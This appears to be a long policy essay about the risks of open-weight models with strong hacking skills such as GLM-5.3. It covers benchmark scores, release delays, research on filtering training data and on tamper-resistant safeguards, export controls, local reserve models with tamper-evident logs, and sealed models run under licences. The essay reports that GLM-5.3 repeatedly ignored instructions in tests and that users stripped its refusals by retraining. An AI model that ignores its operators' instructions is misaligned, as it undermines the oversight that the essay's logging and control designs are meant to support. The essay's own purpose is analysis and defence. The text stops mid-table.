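Anthropic competes with Z.ai and sells access to closed models, so it benefits if customers think open ones are dangerous. But organizations that don't sell models have also found a large jump in ability. Japan's AI Safety Institute found GLM-5.3 more than twice as good as its predecessor at developing exploits, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」* (2026). The security firm Irregular tested it on 13 multi-stage attacks, and it completed three at least once, the best result Irregular had seen from an openly available model, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out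 complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). In separate tests, the model repeatedly ignored instructions, which should worry an owner planning to run it unsupervised.

### Why the scores for GLM-5.3 differ

A reader who looks up GLM-5.3's score on ExploitBench can find 12%, 54% or 61%, depending on who ran the test.

| Tester | Test | GLM-5.3 | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
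| Anthropic | ExploitBench | 12.2% | 13.7% for Claude Mythos Preview |
| Z.ai | ExploitBench | 54.4% | Less than half as much for GLM-5.2 |
| CAISI | ExploitBench | 61.1% | 100% for the best US result |
| CAISI | ExploitGym | 9.4% | 44.4% for the best US result |
| Z.ai | CyberGym | 84.5% | 83.8% for Claude Mythos 5 |

Most of the difference on ExploitBench comes from the scoring method. Anthropic counted only complete exploits, while CAISI gives partial credit for 16 steps, from reaching the faulty code to running the attacker's own code on the target. A model that always managed ten steps but never finished would score 62.5% by CAISI's method and zero by Anthropic's.

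CAISI also took the best of three attempts at each task. If each attempt independently had a 12.2% chance of producing a complete exploit, at least one of three would succeed about 32% of the time. The real increase is probably smaller, because a model tends to succeed repeatedly on easy flaws and fail repeatedly on hard ones.

Z.ai's 54.4% (*Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3*, 2026) almost certainly includes partial credit too, since it is more than four times the rate of complete exploits that Anthropic saw.

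Z.ai's model narrowly beat Mythos 5 on CyberGym, which uses vulnerabilities that people have already found. As noze notes, discovering a new one is a different task. A model can score high on CyberGym and still be well behind the best US models at building exploits, as CAISI found with Z.ai's model. On CAISI's combined measure, it is about four months behind.

An attacker needs only one exploit that works from start to finish, so Anthropic's count comes closest to measuring the immediate danger. Giving partial credit provides earlier warning because it shows when a model is getting closer to a working exploit.

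CAISI and Anthropic both tested the US models with their safeguards switched off. A criminal can get GLM-5.3 without safeguards, but generally can't get the closed models that way.

### What Z.ai's two-week delay could achieve

When Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on August 14, it said it would hold back the weights for two weeks because the model was so good at hacking. In that time it would test the model, strengthen its safeguards and give selected security partners access in controlled environments, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*. Z.ai acknowledged that once it released the weights, it could not control how people used or changed the model.

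The delay could do little to preserve the model's refusals, since people removed them within days, but it could do more to protect the software that attackers would target. Z.ai and its partners reported 2,436 verified vulnerabilities in 269 projects, and Z.ai offered to scan open-source projects with the model. *The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* (2026) describes this service and notes that GLM-5.3 could give companies a cheaper way to find their own bugs.

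But two weeks is a short time for fixing software. Suppose a partner finds a flaw on the first day and the maintainers publish a fix a week later. As in the earlier example about model updates, suppose 20% of users never install fixes and the rest install them with a half-life of 14 days. About 77% of users would still have the flaw when the weights came out after two weeks. With a delay of nearly five months, roughly the time between the start of Project Glasswing and the release of GLM-5.3's weights, only the 20% who never update would still have it.

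Defenders had nearly five months before an open-weight model approached Mythos Preview, according to Anthropic's tests. The defenders in Project Glasswing found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software.

Delaying the release of the weights also gives outsiders time to test a model before the weights are public and can't be recalled. Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on July 16 and planned to publish the weights by July 27, and UK AISI and CAISI jointly evaluated its hacking ability. Neither could have stopped the release. For such tests to be more than advisory, the developer would have to commit beforehand to withholding the weights if the model got a specified result.

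### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

Before publishing the gpt-oss models in August 2025, OpenAI tried to estimate how dangerous they could become if attackers retrained them. Anyone can retrain an open-weight model, so testing it only as released would understate the risk. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), Wallace, Watkins and colleagues at OpenAI therefore trained the larger model to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking.

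Even after this training, gpt-oss did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model from that spring. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below "High", the danger level at which its safety framework requires stronger safeguards. The retrained gpt-oss might have been slightly better at biology than other open-weight models, but it was not much better at biology or hacking. These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish the weights.

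The comparison with o3 was reassuring in 2025, but a year later the best open-weight models were far more capable than o3. The method is still useful, though it would probably give a different result for GLM-5.3, which performs almost as well as a model Anthropic withheld from the public.

If developers compare each release with other open models and approve any that is only slightly more dangerous than the last, the small increases can add up to a large one that nobody decided to accept. A fixed limit, such as OpenAI's "High" level, avoids this, but even if one developer keeps to it, a competitor may release a model that exceeds it.

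A worst-case test can also become outdated after release. The weights stay the same, but people build better tools around them and learn to get more out of them. OpenAI's researchers could only measure what a skilled team could do with gpt-oss in the summer of 2025.

### Filtering the training data

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known test of whether leaving dangerous knowledge out of training data works. The researchers trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, after removing documents about biological threats from the data. They used a list of technical terms to find documents that might be dangerous, then a classifier to check those more closely, so that a biology textbook that merely used one of the terms could stay in. The filtering added less than 1% to the computation needed for training.

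The filtered models knew much less about biological threats, and the researchers saw no loss of ability on unrelated subjects. They then tried to teach the models the missing knowledge by training them on up to 300 million tokens of text about such threats. The filtered models resisted this retraining more than ten times as well as models whose safeguards had been added after the original training.

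A filtered model can still use dangerous information that someone gives it, for example through a search tool, so an attacker who already has the right documents could use them without retraining the model. Filtering makes the attacker find the documents first, which is a real obstacle for a beginner but a smaller one for a trained biologist.

Filters also make mistakes. They can miss dangerous documents, which the model then learns from, or remove so much that the model becomes less useful to doctors and vaccine researchers. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) tries to reduce this problem by confining what a model learns about a subject to particular weights during training and then deleting those weights. The method can still work when some documents about the subject are unlabelled, because the model tends to store what it learns from them in the same weights.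 In a small model, recovering the deleted knowledge took seven times as many training steps as it did with a leading method that removes knowledge after training.

Hacking is harder to prevent by filtering training data than biological misuse is. A developer can leave out the facts that make up a dangerous biological procedure, but finding flaws in software depends on the same understanding of programs that makes a model good at writing them. GLM-5.3's gains came from further training in which, according to Axios, the model practised hacking tasks. Filtering the text used in the first stage of training would not have removed a skill that the model learned later by practice.

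### Training a model to resist tampering

Another approach is to leave the knowledge in the model but try to make the safeguards hard to remove. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2024) describes a method in which a simulated attacker repeatedly tries to undo the safeguards during training, and the developer's program adjusts the weights so that these attempts fail. The resulting models withstood far more retraining than models with ordinary safeguards.

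However, developers can train the model against only the attacks they think of. *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei et al., 2024) tested this method and another, and found that small changes to the attack could defeat them. An attacker can keep a copy of the model and try as many variations as their budget allows, and only one needs to work.

This makes data filtering the more promising of the two, at least for biology. But the filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* were more than 40 times smaller than GLM-5.3, and a larger model may be better at inferring the missing information from related facts left in its training data. Both methods also require the developer to choose to use them, and neither affects weights that are already public.

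### The dispute over open release

People who oppose releasing highly capable weights stress that a release is irreversible. UK AISI has warned that the narrowing gap between open and closed models gives defenders less time to prepare. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, responded to GLM-5.3 within days by warning about open-weight models whose hacking skills are close to the best available.

The other side includes Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, and David Sacks, the former White House adviser. It stresses that closed models leave out defenders who have no special access, and that rivals will release their models anyway. Project Glasswing reached only a tiny share of the hospitals, town councils and volunteer software projects that need protection. Even a company as well known as Hugging Face was refused when it tried to analyse its attack logs.

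According to Newsroom America, Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute thinks the clearest argument for open models is that they prevent a mass concentration of power. This argument doesn't depend on who is ahead in hacking. Someone could accept it and still want developers to hold back a few of the most dangerous models.

Opinions on open-weight models closely match commercial interests. Anthropic and OpenAI earn most of their money from closed models, Hugging Face depends on open ones, and Nvidia, whose chief executive Jensen Huang wants more open American models, sells the chips that run both. Dille (2026) reports in *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models* that the Business Software Alliance, which asked US lawmakers to preserve this access, points to lower costs across many industries. The alliance's members include companies that would benefit.

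The argument about rivals is strong for a developer that is slightly behind. If a similar model will be public next month anyway, withholding weights delays access by only a month. The argument is much weaker for the leader. If Anthropic had published Mythos Preview's weights in April, attackers would have had them nearly five months before GLM-5.3, because no rival was ready to release anything like it.

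The evidence supports the claim that other countries will keep publishing models. Lawfare reports that shortly after the US government made Anthropic withdraw Fable 5 in June, Rio de Janeiro's city government published an open model built on Qwen, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Restraint by American companies alone would limit how capable open models are for only a few months at a time. Lasting restraint would also require the agreement of a handful of Chinese developers, who currently publish the strongest open models.

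Fasano and colleagues accept that GLM-5.3's abilities can help defenders too. The two sides still disagree about whether defenders can fix software faster than attackers can exploit it when both get the same model on the same day. An attacker needs only one unpatched machine, and a fix doesn't help until somebody installs it, so simultaneous release probably favours attackers at first. It may favour defenders over a longer period, since each flaw they fix is gone from every updated machine.

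### Evidence of actual harm

In the spring of 2026, prominent commentators predicted that a model like Mythos Preview would cause a disaster in the hands of criminals. The release of GLM-5.3's weights allows a rough test of that prediction. In early October, more than a month after the release, Nathan Lambert, a researcher who writes about open models, wrote that little had visibly changed. He concluded that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Mythos Preview had leaked in April.

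Within weeks, a wave of announcements revealed critical flaws in widely used software, including the programming platform GitLab. Some people in the industry call this wave "Black October". The Wall Street Journal reported that the specialists who respond to attacks were under strain. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) largely stood by the earlier view but admitted being nervous about it, and doubted that "fine" was the right word for an expensive change in how the industry maintains software.

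A rise in announced flaws could come from defenders with better tools or from attackers whose break-ins bring unknown flaws to light. It also doesn't show which models people used, because the closed models had been finding flaws since April and companies often wait months to announce them. Lambert mentions a large suspected theft at the cryptocurrency exchange Binance at the end of October, but adds that the industry has such a long history of thefts that one more is weak evidence about AI.

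Lambert also distinguishes between an exploit and an attack. Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to build a web page that could take files from the computer of anyone who visited it with Firefox. To use this exploit in an attack, a criminal would still have to get the right people to visit the page, avoid detection and make money from the stolen files. Models can help with these steps too, but each step gives defenders another chance to notice the attack.

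According to Axios, researchers at the security firm Dream found in August that attackers had used open-source AI agents against Taiwan's government. This is weak evidence about open weights, because it happened before GLM-5.3's weights were public and an open-source agent may run on a closed model. The best-documented misuses of local models are still Mali's surveillance system and the Chinese harassment campaigns, which needed no exceptional hacking ability.

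The predictions of immediate disaster look wrong so far, but two or three months is too short to show that the release was safe. Investigators are also least likely to trace misuse to its source when the model runs locally.

### Where export controls can still act

*How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that developers lose control of a model once they publish its weights, and that export controls can still work, but only at the right chokepoints. For a large model, one chokepoint is the weights before publication, while a single company holds them. Another is the hardware needed to run the model. GLM-5.3 needs data-centre chips, so a foreign group without them has to buy or rent some before it can use the weights.

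American law has mostly left published weights alone. A January 2025 rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export-control office, would have required companies to get a licence to export the weights of the most capable closed models, but it exempted open ones. BIS said the benefits of open weights outweighed the risks for the time being, according to *The Open-Weight Paradox*. In May 2025 BIS began to withdraw the rule and told its officials not to enforce it. Tech Policy Press' *Commerce eased its block on Anthropic's Mythos but major questions remain* reports that the control on closed weights is still on the books but unenforced.

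The newest rule, which BIS (2026) announced on November 15, 2026, focuses on remote access to advanced chips. It is intended to stop users who are not allowed to import these chips from renting them in a third country. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the rule restricts sales to third-party data centres in countries under an arms embargo and requires licences for five more countries. The announcement does not mention model weights.

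Such a rule could make it harder for a foreign group to run GLM-5.3 at scale or to train its successor. It will do little to stop someone who needs only a few days on one server, and nothing to stop someone running a model that fits on a laptop. It also leaves Americans free to run whatever they download.

A licensing requirement would apply before weights are published, and the US government may be moving in that direction for some models. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) describes a new federal framework that works like a licensing system in practice. The administration had not published the framework by mid-October, so outsiders could not tell which models it covered. Without knowing that, an American developer of open models could not safely plan a release.

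A licensing requirement would also face a constitutional challenge. American courts have treated computer code as a form of speech, which makes it hard for the government to forbid its publication in advance. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers it unclear whether weights count as speech, since they are numbers that no person wrote or can read, but still recommends building free-speech protections into any licensing system.

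None of this would bind Z.ai or Moonshot, which publish from China. The United States could forbid its own companies to host or use their models, but hospitals and banks that obey the law would then lose access, while criminals could still download the models from foreign sites. According to Just Security, export controls can buy time but are unlikely to succeed once open releases have spread a technology around the world.

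## Keeping a local model in reserve behind a central service

An organization can use a central service for its normal work and keep a weaker local model ready for when that service fails. This sacrifices little oversight because the local model handles few requests. If the central service is down 0.5% of the time, as in the earlier outage example, and the local model can do a quarter of the work, the local model will handle only about one request in 800 over a year.

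Setting up and using a reserve takes seven steps:

1. Rank tasks by how badly people need them during an outage.
2. Choose a local model and test it on the most urgent tasks.
3. Decide what triggers the switch to the reserve.
4. Limit what the reserve can do while it is out of contact with the people who normally oversee the organization's AI.
5. Keep a log of its work that reveals tampering.
6. Upload and review the log when contact returns.
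7. Switch back to the central service.

Hospitals already do something similar for electronic health records, the systems that hold patients' notes, orders and test results. ONC's *Contingency Planning* (2025), a checklist from the US government's health technology office, assumes that every hospital will sometimes lose access to these records. Much of its advice also applies to AI.

### Ranking tasks and testing the reserve

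In *The next cybersecurity test is whether care can continue*, Josephson (2026) advises health organizations to map the work that depends on outside systems and to test fallback procedures with the people who deliver care. A hospital might rank sorting patients' messages and summarizing emergency patients' histories first, discharge letters second and billing codes last. Nurses and doctors should help with the ranking, because a summary that is convenient on one ward may be urgent on another.

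A local model can be good enough for some of this work. Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in Boston, tested six models on 1,303 messages patients had sent through its online portal. *Hospital-run AI rivals cloud models in flagging urgent portal messages* (Bruce, 2026) reports that one locally run model matched the cloud tools, and that OpenAI's GPT-5 missed none of the 134 urgent messages.

With those numbers, a model that called every message non-urgent would still be right about 90% of the time, so a hospital running such a test should count missed urgent messages separately. Even a perfect score on 134 urgent messages doesn't prove much, because a model that misses 2% of urgent messages would catch all 134 about one time in 15.

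The test should also run at full load for several hours. In *HybridInfer* (2026), a local model on a high-end phone gave competitive answers when tested one question at a time. In continuous use it crashed within a few questions, and most long prompts froze the software. A server has better cooling than a phone, but testing it with single questions could miss the same kind of problem.

*What does disaster recovery look like in an AI-centric world?* (Slater-Robins, 2026) notes that an AI service may depend on prompts, settings, reference data and login systems as well as the model, so the reserve needs its own copies of these. If staff use a different password for the reserve, they need to know it before the outage. The server should be on the hospital's backup power, for which ONC recommends two days of generator fuel and enough battery power to last at least ten minutes while the generator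 starts.

### When to switch

A system that switches to its local model only when the internet connection drops will miss many outages. Firebase, Google's service for app developers, can switch an Android app between a cloud model and one on the phone. According to Firebase's *Configuration options for hybrid experiences in Android apps*, an app set to prefer the cloud falls back to the phone's model only when the phone is offline. If the phone is online but the cloud model fails, the app gets an error. This rule would not have helped on September 3, when the providers' services failed while users were still online.

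A hospital could instead send a short test request to the central service every 30 seconds and switch to the local model after four failures in a row. It should count very slow answers as failures, because staff can't use a service that takes minutes to reply. It could switch back only after the central service has worked steadily for half an hour, to avoid going back and forth during a partial repair.

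ONC advises hospitals to activate a backup records site before an unplanned outage reaches two hours. That is too slow for AI services, because an outage like those of September 3 could be nearly over by then. The rest of its advice fits better. Hospitals should have a written policy, with paper copies on the wards, that specifies when to declare an outage, who will be in charge and how staff will be told. They should alert staff by a means that does not depend on the failed system, such as a chain of mobile phone calls.

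A refusal from the central service should not trigger the switch to the local model, because staff could then get around the service's safeguards by asking for something it blocks. A security team in Hugging Face's position may have good reason to use a local model after a refusal, but a named person should approve it.

### What the reserve may do on its own

While the reserve model is out of contact, it may read, draft and summarize for its own site, but it may not send, buy or change anything outside. For example, it can draft a referral letter for a doctor to check and send, but it can't email the letter itself or order drugs from a supplier. Victoria's solar inverters work similarly when they lose contact, as they stop exporting power but keep supplying the house.

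This rule limits the damage a weaker model can do when nobody outside the site is watching it. Staff can correct a bad draft, but it is much harder to undo an order that has already reached a supplier. Drafts can still cause harm, however. A doctor who acts on a summary that leaves out an allergy may harm the patient even though nothing has left the site.

The systems around the reserve model have to enforce its limits, because models can ignore instructions, as GLM-5.3 repeatedly did in tests. When only the AI provider is down, the hospital's email and internet still work, so the reserve could use them if nothing blocked it. The hospital should give it read-only access to patient records and no passwords for email or purchasing, and should use a firewall to block its outside connections.

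The rule suits hospitals because a person usually makes the final decision there already. It would be more disruptive for a warehouse whose AI reorders stock automatically, because someone would have to place every order by hand during an outage. The warehouse could allow small repeat orders from an approved list, but each exception would add an action that a faulty or hijacked model could take without supervision.

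### Logs that reveal tampering

The people who normally oversee the AI can't watch the reserve model during the outage, so they need a reliable record afterward. A common method uses a hash, a short value that is calculated from data and changes if the data changes. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a log in which the program calculates each entry's hash from the entry's contents and the previous entry's hash. If someone edits entry 40, its hash no longer matches, and a checking program reports the first mismatch.

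Keeping such logs takes very little time or storage. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites about 48 microseconds and 512 bytes per event.

A simple chain has a weakness, though. Someone who controls the machine can edit an entry and recalculate every hash after it. Schneier and Kelsey (1998), in *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, offer a solution for a machine that is only occasionally in touch with a trusted one. The two machines first share a secret key, $A_0$. For each entry $j$, the machine that keeps the log then calculates

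$$Y_j = H(Y_{j-1}, E_j, W_j), \qquad Z_j = \mathrm{MAC}_{A_j}(Y_j), \qquad A_{j+1} = H(A_j)$$

- $H$ is the hash function.
- $E_j$ is the encrypted entry, and $W_j$ is its type, such as a request or an answer.
- $Y_j$ is the link in the chain, which depends on all earlier entries.
- $Z_j$ is a seal that only someone with the key $A_j$ can produce.
- $A_{j+1}$ is the next key. As soon as the machine has calculated it, it destroys $A_j$.

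Nobody can run the hash function backwards, so an intruder who takes over after entry 900 finds only key 901 and can't read the first 900 entries or forge replacements. The trusted machine still has $A_0$, so it can recalculate every key and check the whole log when contact returns.

The intruder can still delete entries, but the trusted machine will detect that they are missing. Schneier and Kelsey also stress that no method can protect entries written after the takeover, because the intruder then controls what the compromised machine records. For the same reason, the method can't stop a dishonest administrator who controlled the reserve from the start.

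An intact log may also be incomplete. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) presents a logging system for AI agents but explicitly does not guarantee that every event reaches the log. Finding omissions takes a second record that the AI doesn't write.

*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) illustrates this with an invented case. A firm says a person approves every external email its AI agent sends. The agent's log shows that someone confirmed a particular email, and the mail server shows that it was sent. But the separate server that issues permissions has no approval for it. If that server's records are complete, the firm's claim is false, even though the agent's log appeared to support it.

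A hospital could use its firewall and mail server records to check in the same way whether its reserve model sent anything outside during an outage. If the firewall's records for one of the hours are lost and the others show no violation, nobody can tell whether one occurred. To find missing requests, the hospital could compare the log with a separate count kept by the login server.

Some organizations will soon need such records anyway, because Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to log events automatically. According to Zhao, this duty starts in December 2027 for one group of uses and in August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products. Article 12 does not specify which records would settle a particular claim.

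### Review and return

When contact returns, the reserve first uploads its log, and the security team checks the chain and compares it with the other records. A classifier can then flag possible misuse for people to read, along with a random sample. Clinicians should check answers that affected patients' care. This review can find patients who need a correction and staff who misused the model, but it can't prevent harm during the outage.

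The central provider sees none of this unless the hospital sends it, but that is a small loss if outages are rare.

The hospital should also check the central service before relying on it again, because the provider may have changed something during the repair. A few dozen standard requests with known good answers would be enough to reveal a serious problem.

Work deferred during an outage can be lost or done twice. To prevent losses, ONC recommends a process for entering paper notes into the electronic record and an orderly restart of the links between systems. A central AI service can duplicate work when it runs its old queue after the outage. If a nurse has already written a letter by hand, for example, the patient may receive two. Staff should confirm that they still need a deferred request before the service runs it.

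### A three-hour outage at a hospital group

Suppose a hospital group makes 2,000 AI requests an hour, its local reserve model can handle a quarter of them, and the central service fails for three hours.

| | Per hour | Over three hours |
|---|---|---|
| Requests | 2,000 | 6,000 |
| Served by the reserve | 500 | 1,500 |
| Deferred | 1,500 | 4,500 |
| Records to review | 500 | 1,500 |

The ranking works only if no more than 500 requests an hour are urgent. If 30% were urgent, 100 urgent requests would go unserved every hour. The group would then need a larger server or a stricter definition of "urgent".

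The table also assumes an immediate switch. If the group waited two hours, the reserve would serve only 500 requests in total.

Reading all 1,500 records at two minutes each would take 50 hours of staff time, while reading a random tenth would take five. A classifier that wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless records would add one or two records to that, which is a few minutes of reading. If staff still wanted all 4,500 deferred requests answered, and the central service could handle 3,000 an hour, clearing the queue alongside new requests would take another four and a half hours.

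In the meantime, staff have to do the deferred work by hand or leave it undone. ONC recommends keeping enough paper forms in each patient care area to last at least eight hours, which would also help if the reserve failed. *Less Is More* (2026), a study of a small local model in a mobile word game, likewise recommends never making the product depend on the model. The game shows generic, prewritten hints when the model fails. A blank note template could do the same job for a doctor.

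### Drills and signs of failure

*Nursing Downtime Preparedness*, a toolkit from ANIA, an association of nurses who specialize in information technology, warns that many nurses are unfamiliar with the outage procedures their hospitals already have. ONC recommends an unannounced drill at least once a year and weekly tests of the read-only copy of patient records that staff use in an outage.

The IT department could run a drill by blocking the central service on one ward for an hour without warning, with someone standing by to end the drill if care suffers. Testers would ask the reserve model to email an outside address and check that the attempt fails. They would also alter an entry in a copy of the log and check whether the checking program detects the change. The drill should include the return to the central service, because several problems are likely to appear then.

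| Measure | Success | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Time to switch | A few minutes | Staff hear about the outage from one another |
| Urgent requests | The reserve serves all of them | Urgent requests wait behind routine ones |
| Actions outside the site | Every test attempt fails | The mail server shows a message from the reserve |
| Log | It matches the independent count | Missing entries or a broken chain |
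| Maintenance | Current security fixes, tested after each update | The reserve still runs last year's software |
| Return | Requests to the reserve stop | Some staff keep using it |

Operators can easily forget to patch a reserve server, because nobody notices its condition while it sits idle. Sending it a little routine work every week would reveal a broken login or an outdated setting before an emergency.

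Staff may keep using the reserve model after the central service returns because it is faster or refuses less often. The hospital can prevent this by closing access automatically, but it should also ask staff why they prefer the reserve. If the central service blocks legitimate medical questions, the provider may be able to fix that. The hospital should also look into unexplained switches to the reserve, since an intruder or employee could cut the connection to escape the central service's monitoring.

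Someone also needs to be able to turn off the reserve model. Bruce (2026), in *The AI ‘kill switch’ is becoming a design requirement at health systems*, reports that health technology leaders, including Hasan Ahmad of Parkview Health, now design an AI tool's off switch before launch. The plan for turning off a reserve model must include what staff do next, because the central service may still be down.

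### Products that split work between local and central models

Firebase's arrangement for Android preserves only some kinds of oversight. Developers can use Firebase to monitor requests to the cloud model, but not requests that run on the phone. Each answer is labeled with its source, so a developer could build a separate log. Android also updates the phone's model automatically, so Google can still change the model even though it can't monitor its use in this way.

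The phone's model can't use tools such as web search or call other software, so it already meets much of the rule for a disconnected reserve. It accepts requests of up to about 3,000 English words and temporarily stops answering if an app sends too many in a short time. The app has to download the model before the connection fails.

Developers can write their own rules for choosing a model, based on things like network delay or battery level. Google's *Hybrid inference* cites the writing tools in the Gboard keyboard and a parcel delivery form from the Korean company Kakao Mobility as examples. The developer's records then determine how much anyone can see of the local requests.

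Microsoft sells a larger version of the idea to governments and companies, which can run large AI models on their own premises while connected, intermittently connected or fully disconnected. According to Microsoft (2026), the management software also runs on site when the system is disconnected. The customer's administrators can therefore keep enforcing their own policies during an outage, but Microsoft has no connection through which to monitor the system.

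Researchers have mostly studied a different division of work, in which a small local model answers easy questions and sends hard ones to the cloud. *Routing Without Training* (2026) uses the local model's responses to estimate whether its answer is reliable. *Bridging On-Device and Cloud LLMs for Collaborative Reasoning* (2025) trains the local model to decide when to call the cloud model. In one experiment, the local model sent 30% of requests to the cloud. Its choices remained appropriate when researchers replaced the cloud model with a weaker one, as long as that model was still much stronger than the local one.

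These methods could help a reserve decide which requests to defer until the central service returns. But using them every day would reduce oversight far more than a reserve does. If only 30% of requests reach the cloud, the provider doesn't see the other 70%, whereas in the reserve example it misses about one in 800.

### Organizations that want oversight

These safeguards depend on the organization wanting oversight. The hospital chooses to block the reserve model's connections, keep the log and hand it over. If its managers wanted to hide something, they could run another copy of the model on a different machine, without limits or logs.

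Keeping a local model in reserve does not stop strangers from misusing the same weights. If the hospital's reserve is GLM-5.2, a criminal can download GLM-5.2 too, and the hospital's logs won't record how the criminal uses it. The criminal could do this even if the hospital had no reserve, so keeping one adds little to the risk, provided the hospital secures the server.

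## Placing a sealed model on the customer's hardware under a time-limited licence

If a hospital's reserve model has open weights, its developer can't withdraw it or stop anyone from altering it. A developer can keep some of that control by selling a sealed model, which runs on the customer's hardware but has encrypted weights that the customer can't read or copy. The customer runs it under a time-limited licence, a signed permission that expires unless the developer renews it. The model can then keep working through an outage, and the developer can still withdraw it.

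### How sealing works

Sealing relies on confidential computing, in which a processor encrypts part of its memory so that even the machine's administrators can't read it. Running a sealed model takes six steps.

1. **Deliver the weights.** The developer encrypts the weights and sends them over a network or on a disk. It keeps the key, so the file is useless on its own.
2. **Measure the machine.** When the server starts, the processor calculates a hash of the software it loads, which would reveal any change.
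3. **Prove the machine's state.** The chip signs the hash with a secret key that its manufacturer built in. This step, called attestation, shows the developer that a genuine chip is running the approved software.
4. **Release the key.** If the hash is on the developer's approved list, the developer sends the decryption key in a form that only the protected memory can open. The machine decrypts the weights there.
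5. **Issue the licence.** The developer signs a short file that names the machine, the model version and an expiry time. Software in the protected memory checks the file and stops the model when the time is up.
6. **Renew it.** The machine regularly contacts the developer, attests again and receives a new licence. The same exchange can deliver a corrected model or an order to stop.

The developer can also put its filters in the protected memory. The customer then can't remove them or retrain the model to undo its refusals, as anyone can with an open-weight model. Requests can stay on the customer's premises, so the developer can stop the model and refuse some requests without seeing any of them.

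A licence also needs a clock the owner can't change. An owner who could set the clock back, or restore the machine from a copy made before the licence expired, could run the model indefinitely. *The Open-Weight Paradox* describes a research system called Keyfort that adds trusted timekeeping and blocks such rollbacks. Keyfort's designers moved a protected program to another machine with 0.7 seconds of downtime, but the program held no more than 16 kilobytes of data, and GLM-5.2's weights are tens of millions of times larger.

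### What customers can buy today

Google sells connected and disconnected versions of its closed model Gemini for use on customers' premises, according to *New innovations in Google Distributed Cloud* (Sambi, 2026).

In the connected version documented by Google Cloud, the customer buys a Dell server with eight Nvidia H200 chips, in an exact configuration that Google certifies, and a Google technician installs the software. The server then regularly exchanges data with Google to verify its state, a process called a "heartbeat". If the heartbeat stops for more than 30 minutes, the model shuts down until the heartbeat resumes.

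This arrangement could keep a hospital's AI running while Google's central AI service is down, as long as the heartbeat works. But if the hospital loses its internet connection, the model stops after half an hour. The connected version therefore offers privacy and steady speed more than continuity.

The disconnected version has no such limit. VentureBeat's *Google’s Gemini can now run on a single air-gapped server* (2026) describes one sold by the cloud company Cirrascale. It keeps the model's weights only in memory that is erased when the power goes off. If someone tampers with the protections, the server shuts down and has to go back to Cirrascale, Dell or Google. Customers get a new version of Gemini over a brief private connection, or Cirrascale replaces the whole server. These details come from Cirrascale's chief executive, who was launching the product, so they are not independent evidence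 that the protections work.

Neither Sambi nor VentureBeat mentions an expiry date for the disconnected version. If it has none, Google can withhold the next version but can't stop the current one, and Anthropic is in the same position with Claude Gov. Google's customers can therefore choose a version that runs disconnected for half an hour or one that can apparently do so indefinitely, but they have no intermediate option such as a three-day licence.

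A buyer should also check that the server can reload the model by itself after a power cut, as long as the licence is still valid. If the server has to contact the developer first, a blackout that also takes down the network will leave the site without the model, however long the licence lasts.

Customers can monitor their own use in both versions. Sambi describes software that can log every request, and SiliconANGLE (2025) mentions audit logs and detailed access controls. But customers may have to use an older model. Google's documentation for the connected version lists only Gemini 2.5 Flash, from 2025, although Google began previewing newer Flash models for these customers in April 2026.

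### Proposals that need new chips

Some researchers want to license the chip as well as the model. A chip without a valid licence would slow down or stop whatever it was running, so chip licensing could also cover open-weight models.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates 20 hardware mechanisms by how close they are to use. Attestation that builds on today's commercial chips needs some engineering but no basic research. Off-switches inside chips still need research, as does attestation that can withstand a hostile government with physical access.

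One proposal, called FlexHEG (Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees), would put an AI chip and a second processor in a tamper-proof enclosure. The second processor would check everything going into and out of the chip against agreed rules. If someone broke into the enclosure, it would erase its secrets and could permanently disable the chip.

Another design spreads thousands of tiny security circuits across the chip. Each stops a piece of essential logic when the licence runs out. With 10,000 circuits of 40,000 transistors each, the design would use 400 million transistors, or 0.5% of those on an Nvidia H100. An attacker would have to defeat many circuits instead of one, but each would have little room for defences.

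Neither design exists as a product. Ansari cites an estimate that chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop such mechanisms, and that enough of the new chips would come into use only after another four years. Even if work had started when Ansari's study came out in April 2026, enough chips would not be in use until some time between late 2031 and 2034.

Large sealed models may face a more immediate limit, because Ansari reports that confidential computing on graphics chips did not yet support work spread across several chips. Google's eight-chip servers don't disprove this, since each chip could run its own copy of a small model. NVIDIA says its newer Blackwell chips can run Gemini in a protected environment. But a model the size of GLM-5.2 needs at least six H200s, so a buyer who wants one that large should check that the protection covers all the chips together.

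### How long a licence should last

Let $L$ be the length of the licence and $r$ the time between renewals, both in hours. Each renewal moves the expiry time to $L$ hours ahead. If the connection fails just after a renewal, the model can run for another $L$ hours. If it fails just before one, the site has already used up $r$ hours of the licence. The time $T$ for which the model keeps running offline is therefore

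$$L - r \le T \le L$$

With a 72-hour licence renewed every hour, a model can keep running for at least 71 hours after its site loses connection. But if the developer withdraws the model, an owner who keeps a copy offline can also go on using it for up to 72 hours. A connected copy stops within an hour, because it receives the order to stop at its next renewal.

| Licence length | Renewal | Survives disconnection for at least | Withdrawn copy can run offline for up to | Connected copy stops within |
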